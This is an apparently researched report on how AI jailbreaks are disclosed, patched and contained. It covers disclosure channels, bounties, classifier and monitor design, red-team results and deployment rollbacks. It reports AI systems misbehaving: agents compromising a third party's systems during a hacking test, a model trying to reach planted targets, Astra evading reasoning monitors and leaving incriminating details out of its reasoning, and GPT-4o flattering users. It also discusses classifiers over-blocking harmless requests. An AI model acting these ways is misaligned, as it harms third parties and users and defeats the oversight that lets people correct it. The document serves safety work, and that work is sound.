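CERT/CC has tried using the software disclosure process for jailbreaks. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), CERT/CC's advisory VU#667211, describes two techniques that got past the safeguards of many services with almost the same wording. David Kuzsmar reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. The first worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the second on all of these except Meta AI. CERT/CC considered each technique low in severity on its own, but thought the risk was greater because they worked on so many systems.

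The coordinator notified five vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March, and X, which it listed as the vendor of Grok, on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the first five had 50 days to respond and X had 17. A single deadline is hard to apply fairly when the coordinator adds vendors over time.

Only DeepSeek's answer appears in the advisory. The company called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture, and said it would keep improving its protections. CERT/CC marks DeepSeek "Not Affected" by the first technique, even though the same advisory lists DeepSeek among the services on which the technique worked. DeepSeek hadn't denied that the jailbreak worked but disputed what kind of problem a jailbreak is, and a status field designed for software can't record that answer well.

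The advisory shows no statement and a status of "Unknown" for Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X, and it has no entry for Microsoft. CERT/CC reports that various vendors have changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it doesn't say which vendors or when. The process meant the two finders didn't have to follow up with seven companies themselves, but it gave customers almost nothing they could check, such as a repaired version.

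### Standard reports, legal protection and shared distribution

In 2025 Shayne Longpre and many co-authors proposed a system for disclosing AI flaws that outsiders find. Piao and colleagues summarise it as a call for standardised reporting, legal protection for researchers and relays that pass reports along the supply chain.

FLARE-AI, the 2026 follow-up, turns the reporting and distribution parts into working software. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Only 3 of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and the forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Recipients said they urgently needed to know whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google asked.

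With FLARE-AI, a person who finds a flaw fills in one form, with 6 required fields and up to 30 in all. The finder can then send the report, in a machine-readable format, to any of dozens of developers, agencies, flaw databases and coordinators. The finder first answers questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to hold even as evidence. If the report involves such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities and ends there. FLARE-AI stores no reports by default, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws for an attacker to steal.

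Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that the tool came out in July 2026, is at an early stage, and depends on laboratories choosing to engage. Several recipients have committed to connecting their systems to it, but Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether it gets flaws fixed faster. Each additional recipient is also another place from which a report can leak, so the finder of a serious jailbreak would probably do better to start with the affected developers and one coordinator.

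Legal protection has moved more slowly. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. The US Justice Department has said since 2022 that it won't prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. But an executive at HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other firms, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

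HackerOne (2026) announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* explains that companies that adopt the safe harbour promise not to take legal action over authorised research and to support researchers if somebody else does. This helps only with companies that sign up, and a promise not to sue doesn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account. Anthropic's own policy offers a safe harbour for testing its computer systems but excludes adversarial testing of its models, and it gives a separate email address for reporting jailbreaks.

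### Bug bounties and the Fable 5 programme

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws, which rewards skilled work and competes with what a criminal might offer for the same information. In 2024 Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in fields such as chemical and biological weapons.

As of August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both ran bounties for jailbreaks in those fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that Anthropic's agreement forbade them to discuss even repaired jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent. It was unclear whether someone who found a jailbreak that worked on both companies' models could tell both. Such agreements can keep a report from other developers who need it.

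The HackerOne programme that Anthropic launched for Fable 5 after the June shutdown has much looser terms. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other vendors about it, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock. The programme doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

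Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the shutdown. A more charitable explanation for part of it is that detailed answers about a pathogen are dangerous to publish even after the developer has blocked the technique that produced them. That is a reason to keep prompts and outputs secret, but it doesn't justify stopping a researcher from warning a second developer.

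Elsewhere, someone who finds a flaw may have no usable way to report it. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave respond that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Even if Google is right that the underlying weakness takes long-term work to fix, it could still benefit from hearing about each new way to exploit it.

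British officials take a more favourable view of bounty programmes. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI considered the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties a potentially useful way to keep safeguards effective after release.

### Sharing among the laboratories

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can also warn its competitors. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to do this. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can exchange information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as particular attackers, and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use the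 information only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests.

These limits address the reasons a company might stay silent. The Forum warns that firms will share less if they expect sharing to lead to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a commercial disadvantage. It also wants lawmakers to avoid rules that automatically require a finding to be reported to the state once it has been shared.

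The Frontier Model Forum said in a February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement, and that it planned to try sharing with other AI companies. In May it said the exchange had led to concrete safety improvements. It hasn't published how many jailbreaks members shared or how quickly anyone fixed them, so outsiders can't judge how much difference the sharing makes.

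The group is also limited by its membership. In May it did not include DeepSeek, Mistral or Grok's developer, though all three had services listed in VU#667211. A technique shared only among the six members can still work on every other developer's models.

### Amazon's report to the government

Amazon belongs to the Forum, sells Claude through its cloud and is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had several private ways to report its finding on Fable 5. It went to the White House instead, or perhaps as well. Nolan (2026) says that chief executive Andy Jassy raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June. The export control directive arrived the next afternoon. By comparison, Project Zero gives vendors seven days to fix a flaw before publishing it, even when attackers are already using it.

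It isn't clear from the reporting whether Amazon told Anthropic first, or whether it chose this route freely. Politico quoted an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, which would put Amazon in a different position from a company that volunteered a competitor's flaw. An Amazon spokesperson would say only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks.

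There are reasonable arguments for telling the government. Officials can warn the operators of power grids or hospitals, which a developer may be unable to do. Coordinated disclosure also allows for telling the government. Before publication, CERT/CC informs its sponsors and any critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. A finder might also expect the developer to play the problem down. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would never have intervened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

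But officials needed Anthropic to repair Fable 5. Anthropic says its engineers had only verbal evidence and a 90-minute deadline, which would have made the problem hard to reproduce. If a group linked to China had already used the technique, as was suspected, Anthropic needed to know more than anyone, so that it could search its logs. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House never mentioned the suspicion.

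The choice of a single developer was also odd. The security expert Alex Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved, said the findings didn't appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). If so, other developers should have received the same report. Telling the government first, without making sure that Anthropic got the full written report, would have been harder to defend than telling both at the same time.

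The episode may make people less willing to report flaws. The policy researcher Ben Murphy warned that it could discourage laboratories from being open with the government. It may also discourage independent experts from assessing disputed findings, because administration officials called Katie Moussouris a "radical Democrat" after Anthropic asked her to assess Amazon's report.

### A permanent office for jailbreak reports

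Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the United States could now stop the spread of a frontier model but had not settled who should decide to do so, or on what evidence. The CNAS proposal would give this job to CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA). They would run a standing process to reproduce and rate jailbreaks, share findings across the government and authorise publication. They would also meet model providers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently had the advantage.

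Under such a process, Amazon could have sent its report to staff able to test it before anybody ordered a shutdown. The CNAS proposal is weaker on publication because it sets no deadline and leaves the decision to the government, whereas CERT/CC's deadline applies whether or not a vendor cooperates. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, partly by exploiting flaws in computer systems, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret.

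Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse. It would notify every affected laboratory and the relevant government bodies at the same time and allow a limited period for a fix. It would then help the finder publish and pay the finder a bounty from a fund that the laboratories support. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long fixes took. This is closer to what worked in software, although a body that depends on the laboratories for money and cooperation would need protection from their influence.

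Developers can share information before either institution exists. In June Anthropic committed to notifying the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to sharing its new safeguards for independent testing. It also said it would take part in a federal clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which an executive order had established on 2 June. These commitments bind only Anthropic and concern what the developer tells the government, so someone who finds a flaw and distrusts the developer still needs somewhere else to report it.

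### Publishing or withholding

The oldest argument for publishing a flaw is that it makes vendors act. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software that found disclosure greatly speeds up the release of patches. Barton-Cooper's unanswered report to SpaceXAI suggests that AI developers need some pressure too. Some developers also have a legal reason to stay silent, since a written record of a danger might later help someone sue them. But a finder can apply considerable pressure without revealing the technique. An announcement in Project Zero's style, giving the developer, the model and the date of the report, would by itself embarrass the developer.

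Another argument for publishing is that secrecy protects little because attackers can find jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that work by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple, public techniques. Hiding one of so many barely slows a skilled attacker, though a published prompt may be all an unskilled attacker needs. The large number of jailbreaks also weakens the case for publishing, since forcing a developer to fix one out of hundreds doesn't make the model much safer unless the fix covers the whole class.

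The case for withholding a prompt that exploits the flaw is that publishing it helps attackers immediately and customers hardly at all. Customers can install a patch after a software advisory, but they can't patch a hosted model. Downstream deployers can take some precautions, such as restricting what an AI agent can access, and other developers can test their own models. Deployers need to know that the flaw exists and what it unlocks, and other developers can get the technique privately.

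Keeping a jailbreak secret can also make it look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic's CJS scale scores a secret technique zero for discoverability, so an NDA can lower a jailbreak's rating and make a fix seem less urgent, even though someone else may find the same technique a week later. A developer could also calculate the score the jailbreak would get if it became public, and use that score to schedule the fix.

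Finders can resolve much of the disagreement by publishing different parts of a finding at different times. Within days, they could announce that a flaw exists, unless the announcement itself would make the technique easy to guess. They could publish a general account once the developer has a fix or the deadline has passed, which is roughly what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to allow. They would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. Keeping these secret indefinitely seems right for biological and chemical weapons. But once every affected developer has blocked a minor cyber jailbreak, secrecy mostly deprives other researchers of a useful example.

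The decision is hardest when a developer ignores the report or says that no fix is possible. CERT/CC's rule for software would still call for publication after 45 days. The finder of a dangerous jailbreak could follow that rule without revealing the prompt, by publishing only the model's name, the kind of harm and the date of each unanswered message.

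## Patching a model that its developer hosts

The developer of a hosted model can change what every user gets without users installing anything. The quickest fixes change only the software around the model, and the slowest produce a new model. A developer can start with a crude fix and replace it when a better one is ready. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

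### Filters and added instructions

The fastest fix is a filter that blocks requests containing certain patterns of text. Another quick option is to add an instruction to every request that tells the model how to handle a particular kind of trick. An engineer could probably deploy either within hours, though a careful company would first test it on ordinary traffic to see what else it blocks. Neither fix changes the model's weights, so an attacker who rewords a request enough to get past it can still use the same abilities.

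An experiment from 2024 gives some idea of how much quick fixes can achieve. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assumed that no defence would stop every jailbreak and asked whether a developer could block a whole family of them after seeing only a few examples. They took six published kinds of attack and showed each defence a handful of successful ones, sometimes just one of each kind. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations of each kind, a step they called proliferation, so that the defence had more to learn from. They protected GPT-4o and two small open-weight models in this way, and tried five fixes:

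- **A pattern filter.** A language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the known attacks. After one example of each kind, new attacks succeeded less than a fifteenth as often as before. The filter did much worse against altered versions of the attacks.
- **An added instruction.** A language model composed a passage to append to users' requests. This sometimes worked better against altered attacks than against the originals, but it gained little from extra examples.
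- **A similarity check.** A simple statistical classifier worked from numerical summaries of the prompts. It also lost much of its effect when the attacks changed.
- **Examples for the existing safety classifier.** The classifier received the five most similar known attacks to read alongside each request. It coped with altered attacks better than the pattern filter did.
- **A retrained safety classifier.** The researchers trained the classifier further on the attacks, the imitations and a set of harmless requests. It blocked the most attacks of both sorts.

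All five methods made the models refuse more harmless requests, though Peng and colleagues considered the increases acceptable. The retrained classifier raised refusals the least.

### Retraining the safety classifier

Given one example of each kind of attack, the retrained classifier in that experiment cut the success rate by 99.6% for those kinds and by 93.6% for altered versions. Most of this reduction depended on the imitations. Without them, about 12% of attacks still succeeded on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set.

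These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Peng and colleagues chose the altered attacks themselves, whereas a real attacker would probe the repaired system and adapt to its responses. They also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which isn't guaranteed. They warned against relying on quick repair when a single answer could cause great harm. Quick repair works better when an attacker needs a long series of exchanges, because the developer has time to notice and respond.

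Retraining a classifier at a large company takes longer than it did in the experiment. Anthropic trains its classifiers on examples produced from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes one full retraining cycle, which took several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training examples, retrained the classifier and tested the result.

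The repair of Fable 5 in June was faster. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June and announced the new classifier on 30 June, so the work took at most 18 days, including the time spent reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. Anthropic reports that the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier fails, the model may still reveal something, but Anthropic says it would be too little to help an attacker. As before, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the classifier blocks.

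The 99% figure comes from Anthropic, which built the fix, and applies to only one technique. CAISI tested the safeguards again after the change, and Anthropic reported that the result was favourable. That result covered the safeguards as a whole, so it is some evidence that the fix works but doesn't confirm the 99% figure.

Anthropic described a repair to the classifier beside Fable 5, although Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* called the result a new version of the model. A user who does no security work might notice no difference, and somebody who finds a different way past the classifier would reach the same abilities as before.

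A week into the suspension, the blogger thezvi doubted in *AI #173* that any such repair could work, arguing that nobody can separate offensive from defensive coding finely enough for a classifier to enforce the difference. On this view, Anthropic could either stop trying to block requests for offensive code or take away much of Fable 5's ability to write code. Anthropic has since done a little of both. The June classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and a later model, Fable 5.1, openly permits some of what the classifiers used to block. Still, Fable 5 remained useful for coding after the repair, so the choice was less stark than thezvi suggested, at least for one known technique.

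### The safety margin and its cost

A classifier doesn't sort requests neatly into safe and dangerous. It gives each one a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system blocks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain how this works in a system that Anthropic built to stop help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a very cheap detector that reads the protected model's internal activity, scores every exchange as the model writes its answer. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model examines the exchange too, and the system combines the two results:

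final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic sets the threshold for blocking requests far below the point where they look more harmful than not, so only requests that look clearly safe get through. The harmless requests blocked as a result make up the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin also helps against jailbreaks. A jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score by making it look more innocent to the classifier. If the threshold is just below the scores of dangerous requests, a slight disguise is enough to get them through. With a wide margin, they need a much better disguise, and a mediocre one works only for requests that were already nearly harmless. Anthropic thinks this is what happened in Amazon's case, where the technique unlocked routine defensive work that the classifiers had been blocking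 as a precaution.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks. If its classifier blocks 99% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.5% of everything else, it would stop 990 attacks a day but also block about 50,000 legitimate requests.

- Attacks that get through: 1,000 × 1% = 10.
- Harmless requests blocked: 9,999,000 × 0.5% = 49,995, or about 50,000.

The system blocks about 51,000 requests, of which only 990 are attacks. So about 98% of the blocked requests are harmless, even though the classifier is right far more often than not. This happens because attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary requests produces many more false blocks than correct ones.

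Now suppose the developer lowers the threshold until the classifier blocks 99.9% of attacks, and this doubles the false positive rate to 1%. The classifier then blocks nine more attacks each day, but also about 50,000 more harmless requests, or more than 5,000 for each additional attack. That tradeoff might be worthwhile if the attacks concern biological weapons, but it plainly isn't for minor hacking questions that any search engine can answer.

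Error rates in real use vary a great deal between systems. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, without blocking anything. The first stage, a probe, sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. An earlier version had refused 0.38%. These classifiers cover only weapons of mass destruction, which few people ask about. Cybersecurity is harder because ordinary programmers routinely discuss flaws in code.

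Passing a blocked request to Opus 4.8 reduces the disruption for someone who asks a single question, but it helps less when the model is partway through a long task. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, it scored any task on which the safeguards intervened as zero.

A developer can reduce false positives by narrowing the margin, but this lets more attacks through. Training the classifier to tell similar requests apart can also reduce false positives, without necessarily letting more attacks through. Anthropic seems to have done both for biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone make a biological weapon. The company estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months.

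Anthropic released the retrained classifier on 7 August. In the company's tests, it reduced biology-related fallbacks, where a weaker model answers instead of Fable 5, by about 85%. Fable 5 can now explain a blood test or help a nurse with a clinical question. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

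Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% figure describes the benefit to users, and judging any added risk would require a separate figure for missed harmful requests. Loosening a safeguard deserves the same testing as tightening one, because either change can let through an attack that used to fail.

### Monitoring accounts

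A classifier usually examines one conversation at a time, while account monitoring looks for patterns across many, such as a user who keeps rewording a blocked request. Monitoring changes how the service treats particular users without affecting anyone else. Engineers can add a new warning sign quickly, but suspicious behaviour has to build up before anyone can recognise it. Catching an attacker may therefore take days or weeks, and the attacker may get what they wanted in that time.

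OpenAI uses monitoring as part of its response to jailbreaks of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. Astra was its first model to reach what the company calls the Critical level of hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. OpenAI also gives its monitoring systems more context on high-risk users, so that they can catch abuse they would miss in any one exchange. Focusing on these users makes better use of a safety margin, because most of the false positives fall on people the company already has some reason to suspect. However, these may well include researchers who study attacks professionally.

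Monitoring matters because attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. So the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If monitoring cuts the attacker off after 10 attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%. Raising the block rate to 99.9% while allowing 100 attempts gives almost the same result, so a developer that can't improve its classifier quickly may do as well by limiting retries. But a determined attacker can open more accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* mentions that people copying its models' abilities use thousands of fake accounts.

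Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. If an attacker keeps sending nearly the same prompt, the classifier will probably block every attempt for the same reason, and the true chance of success is well below 63%. If the attacker learns from each failure, the chance may be well above 63%. A 1% average could also mean that one prompt in a hundred works every time, so the first person to find it can use it indefinitely and share it with others.

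Classifiers trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. Two that each miss 1% of attacks will therefore usually miss more together than the one in 10,000 expected if their errors were independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of two ordinary classifiers were more closely correlated than those of a classifier and a probe. As a result, combining a classifier with a probe stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. A developer that wants a second layer should build a different kind of detector.

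Monitoring also requires someone to keep the data, which business customers often object to. Anthropic is introducing a system in which customers store the records on their own cloud infrastructure and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and its successor with no data retention. That presumably leaves no old traffic from those customers to search when someone reports a new jailbreak.

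### Further training of the model

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse the attack. This changes the weights, so it protects against some requests that the classifiers miss. It takes at least weeks, because the developer has to prepare the training, run it, and repeat its other tests in case the training changed something else. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened the model's protections.

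OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two are different models, so some of the improvement may come from something other than the new safety training. Astra still doesn't refuse 8.5% of the requests, which would be a lot if refusals were the only safeguard, so OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring.

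OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company trained Astra to have an adjustable refusal boundary. This lets the service make the model stricter for a risky account without maintaining a second model.

Training seems most useful when the hazard is the model's own conduct and no attacker is involved. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised a third party's systems while taking a hacking test. OpenAI later put the hardest tasks from that test in a simulated environment and planted tempting targets there. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. A classifier that looks for malicious requests would have little to detect here, because the instructions were legitimate. However, OpenAI built this test around an incident it had already learned from, so Astra's result doesn't rule out similar behaviour in less familiar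 settings.

For preventing jailbreaks, the classifier may matter more than the model. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which the whole system's resistance to attack depended mainly on the strength of its classifiers. That helps explain why the company used a new classifier in June. It could train and test one in a couple of weeks without changing Fable 5 itself.

### A replacement model

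The slowest fix is to release a new model with better safeguards. This lets a developer reconsider both what to block and how reliably to block it. It takes months, and customers then have to check that their products work with the new model. The old model also needs protection while it stays in service.

Anthropic took this step later in 2026 with Claude Fable 5.1. It expects the cyber safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, than they did with Fable 5. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in software. The classifiers still send requests for exploits, penetration testing and scans of compiled programs to a weaker model.

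This is a reversal, since most of Amazon's June report concerned Fable 5 identifying vulnerabilities. In its July categories, Anthropic had already classed this work as low-risk if other models could find the same flaws, and it acted on that view with the successor. Some of what its engineers patched in June therefore seems to have been behaviour the company was willing to allow once it had safeguards it trusted to stop the next step.

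A new model can also close a loophole that a classifier doesn't cover. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic restricted a feature of its programming interface that people had used to copy the model's reasoning. The restriction applies only to new accounts until a later model comes out, because an immediate change for everyone would have broken some customers' software.

### How long patches last

Most evidence on durability comes from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, paid people to attack four successive versions of the company's weapons classifiers. The testers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model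 would give, and as a universal jailbreak if it did so for all eight.

| Classifier system | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, checking requests and answers separately | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
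| Production system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The last row shows the result Anthropic reported in January 2026 after about 1,700 hours of testing. The result is good, and the system needed about a fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier in the second row. But testers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities that the improvement from one row to the next is uncertain. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have found about 1.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one isn't much of a change. Even at the previous generation's rate, they would have found only 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none by chance about one time in nine.

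A zero in the last column also depends on who tested the system. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak of the two-stage system, but expert testers working outside the bounty found some, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The production system is newer and may be stronger, but experts might still find a universal jailbreak despite its zero.

CNAS reports that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, and that its jailbreak of Fable 5 took hours to days. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's January result, because the safeguards belong to different companies and cover different subjects. But they do suggest that red-teaming figures go out of date, since an unchanged patch can become less effective as attackers' tools improve. CNAS links the quick jailbreaks to a stronger automated search method that AISI had developed in February.

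CNAS argues that no patch can be complete, because a classifier learns from a finite set of examples which requests are harmful. More examples make it more accurate, but it will always misclassify some requests.

An attacker who gets past the classifiers may in effect be using a much less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues found that two methods of evading classifiers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74%, one to 32% and the other to 49%. The difference between the two is a reason for caution, since an attacker could look for a method that reduces the model's performance less.

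### Checking that a patch works

A good test of a patch uses variants of the reported attack that the classifier has never seen, preferably written by people who had no part in making the training examples. Repeating the reported attack is the easiest test, but it proves very little because the developer trained the classifier on that attack. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes and classifiers, they used only the work of testers whose attacks had never been used in training.

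To be reasonably confident that a patch blocks over 99% of attacks, a tester needs to make about 300 representative attempts and have all of them blocked, since a patch that blocks exactly 99% would block all 300 only about 5% of the time. If the tester makes only 20 attempts and all are blocked, the true block rate could still be well below 90%. The developer should also run the patch on a sample of ordinary traffic, without actually blocking anything, to count the harmless requests it would block.

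Outside testers can look for weaknesses that the developer didn't think of. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic commissioned tests from two organisations as well as automated attacks by Gray Swan, and found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The threshold for a critical rating is high, so less severe jailbreaks may still exist. The experience with the two-stage classifiers suggests that a few experts with automated tools are worth including, since they may find weaknesses that a large number of paid amateurs miss.

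Regression tests check whether later changes have undone a repair. The developer keeps every jailbreak it has received and tries them all again whenever it changes the model or its safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from its previous rounds of testing and added a new round with its latest automated attackers. Anthropic's safeguards especially need such tests after an update that makes them more permissive, like the biology change in August. The collection of old jailbreaks is itself dangerous, so the developer has to store it securely.

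Testing before deployment can't anticipate every hazard, so someone has to keep monitoring the model after release. OpenAI runs a rapid-response programme that investigates new findings around the clock. Monitors also need retesting when the model changes, because one that worked on the old model may miss the same conduct in the new one. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating details in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors that read this reasoning, it sometimes succeeded.

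Developers sometimes hold back a new model because they judge their safeguards inadequate for it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Holding back an unreleased model costs the company revenue but doesn't interrupt users' work, whereas a hurried patch to a released model often does.

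## Restricting, rolling back, suspending or retiring a hosted model

A patch can take hours or months. Until it is ready, the developer can restrict some users or features, return to an older version, or switch the model off. The response needs to be strong enough to contain the hazard without needlessly interrupting the work of people who did nothing wrong.

### The deployment-corrections toolkit

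*Deployment corrections*, a 2023 plan by O'Brien and colleagues for handling problems after a model's release, is still a good list of the options. It divides five kinds of restriction into 20 specific tools, which a developer can combine.

| Kind | Examples | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block known offenders; keep a list of approved users (an allowlist) | The people blocked, or everyone not on the list |
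| Frequency | Cap prompts per hour, calls to other software, or the number of users or applications | Mostly heavy users |
| Features | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can consider at once, stop customers from fine-tuning it, limit how far it acts alone | Anyone who needs the feature |
| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions, cut off web browsing | Customers in the affected fields |
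| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut the power, destroy the weights, or bar its return until an independent review | Everyone |

These tools help only if the company can use them quickly, so O'Brien and colleagues added a four-stage process adapted from cybersecurity.

During preparation, the company works out which dangers it might face and what evidence would make it act. If it learned that somebody had used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen, for example, it could, under its plan, limit the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had a fix. The company also has to decide in advance who may give the order. On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies consider sharing authority in a similar way. In one of their scenarios, the night shift shuts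 down a misbehaving model while the chief executive is asleep, because the written plan allows it.

Monitoring means testing the deployed model, watching how people use it, and separating real incidents from false alarms. During execution, the company first contains the problem, for example by disabling one account, and then removes the cause. During recovery, it tests the repair, decides whether the model can return, and works out why its earlier checks missed the problem.

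Laboratories have since adopted much of this. Anthropic has output filters, a fallback model and an allowlist for Mythos 5, and OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster than usual for safety reasons. The thresholds for taking such measures are less developed. Anthropic has promised to act quickly against the most severe jailbreaks, but it doesn't specify the severity level at which it would take a model down or the conditions for bringing one back.

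### Rolling back an update to GPT-4o

A rollback works best when an update has introduced the fault and the previous version is still available. OpenAI was in this position in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the favourable numbers. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks the update's combined changes weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

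The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version overnight and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday. OpenAI thus reversed the update about four days after it had reached all users. The service had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

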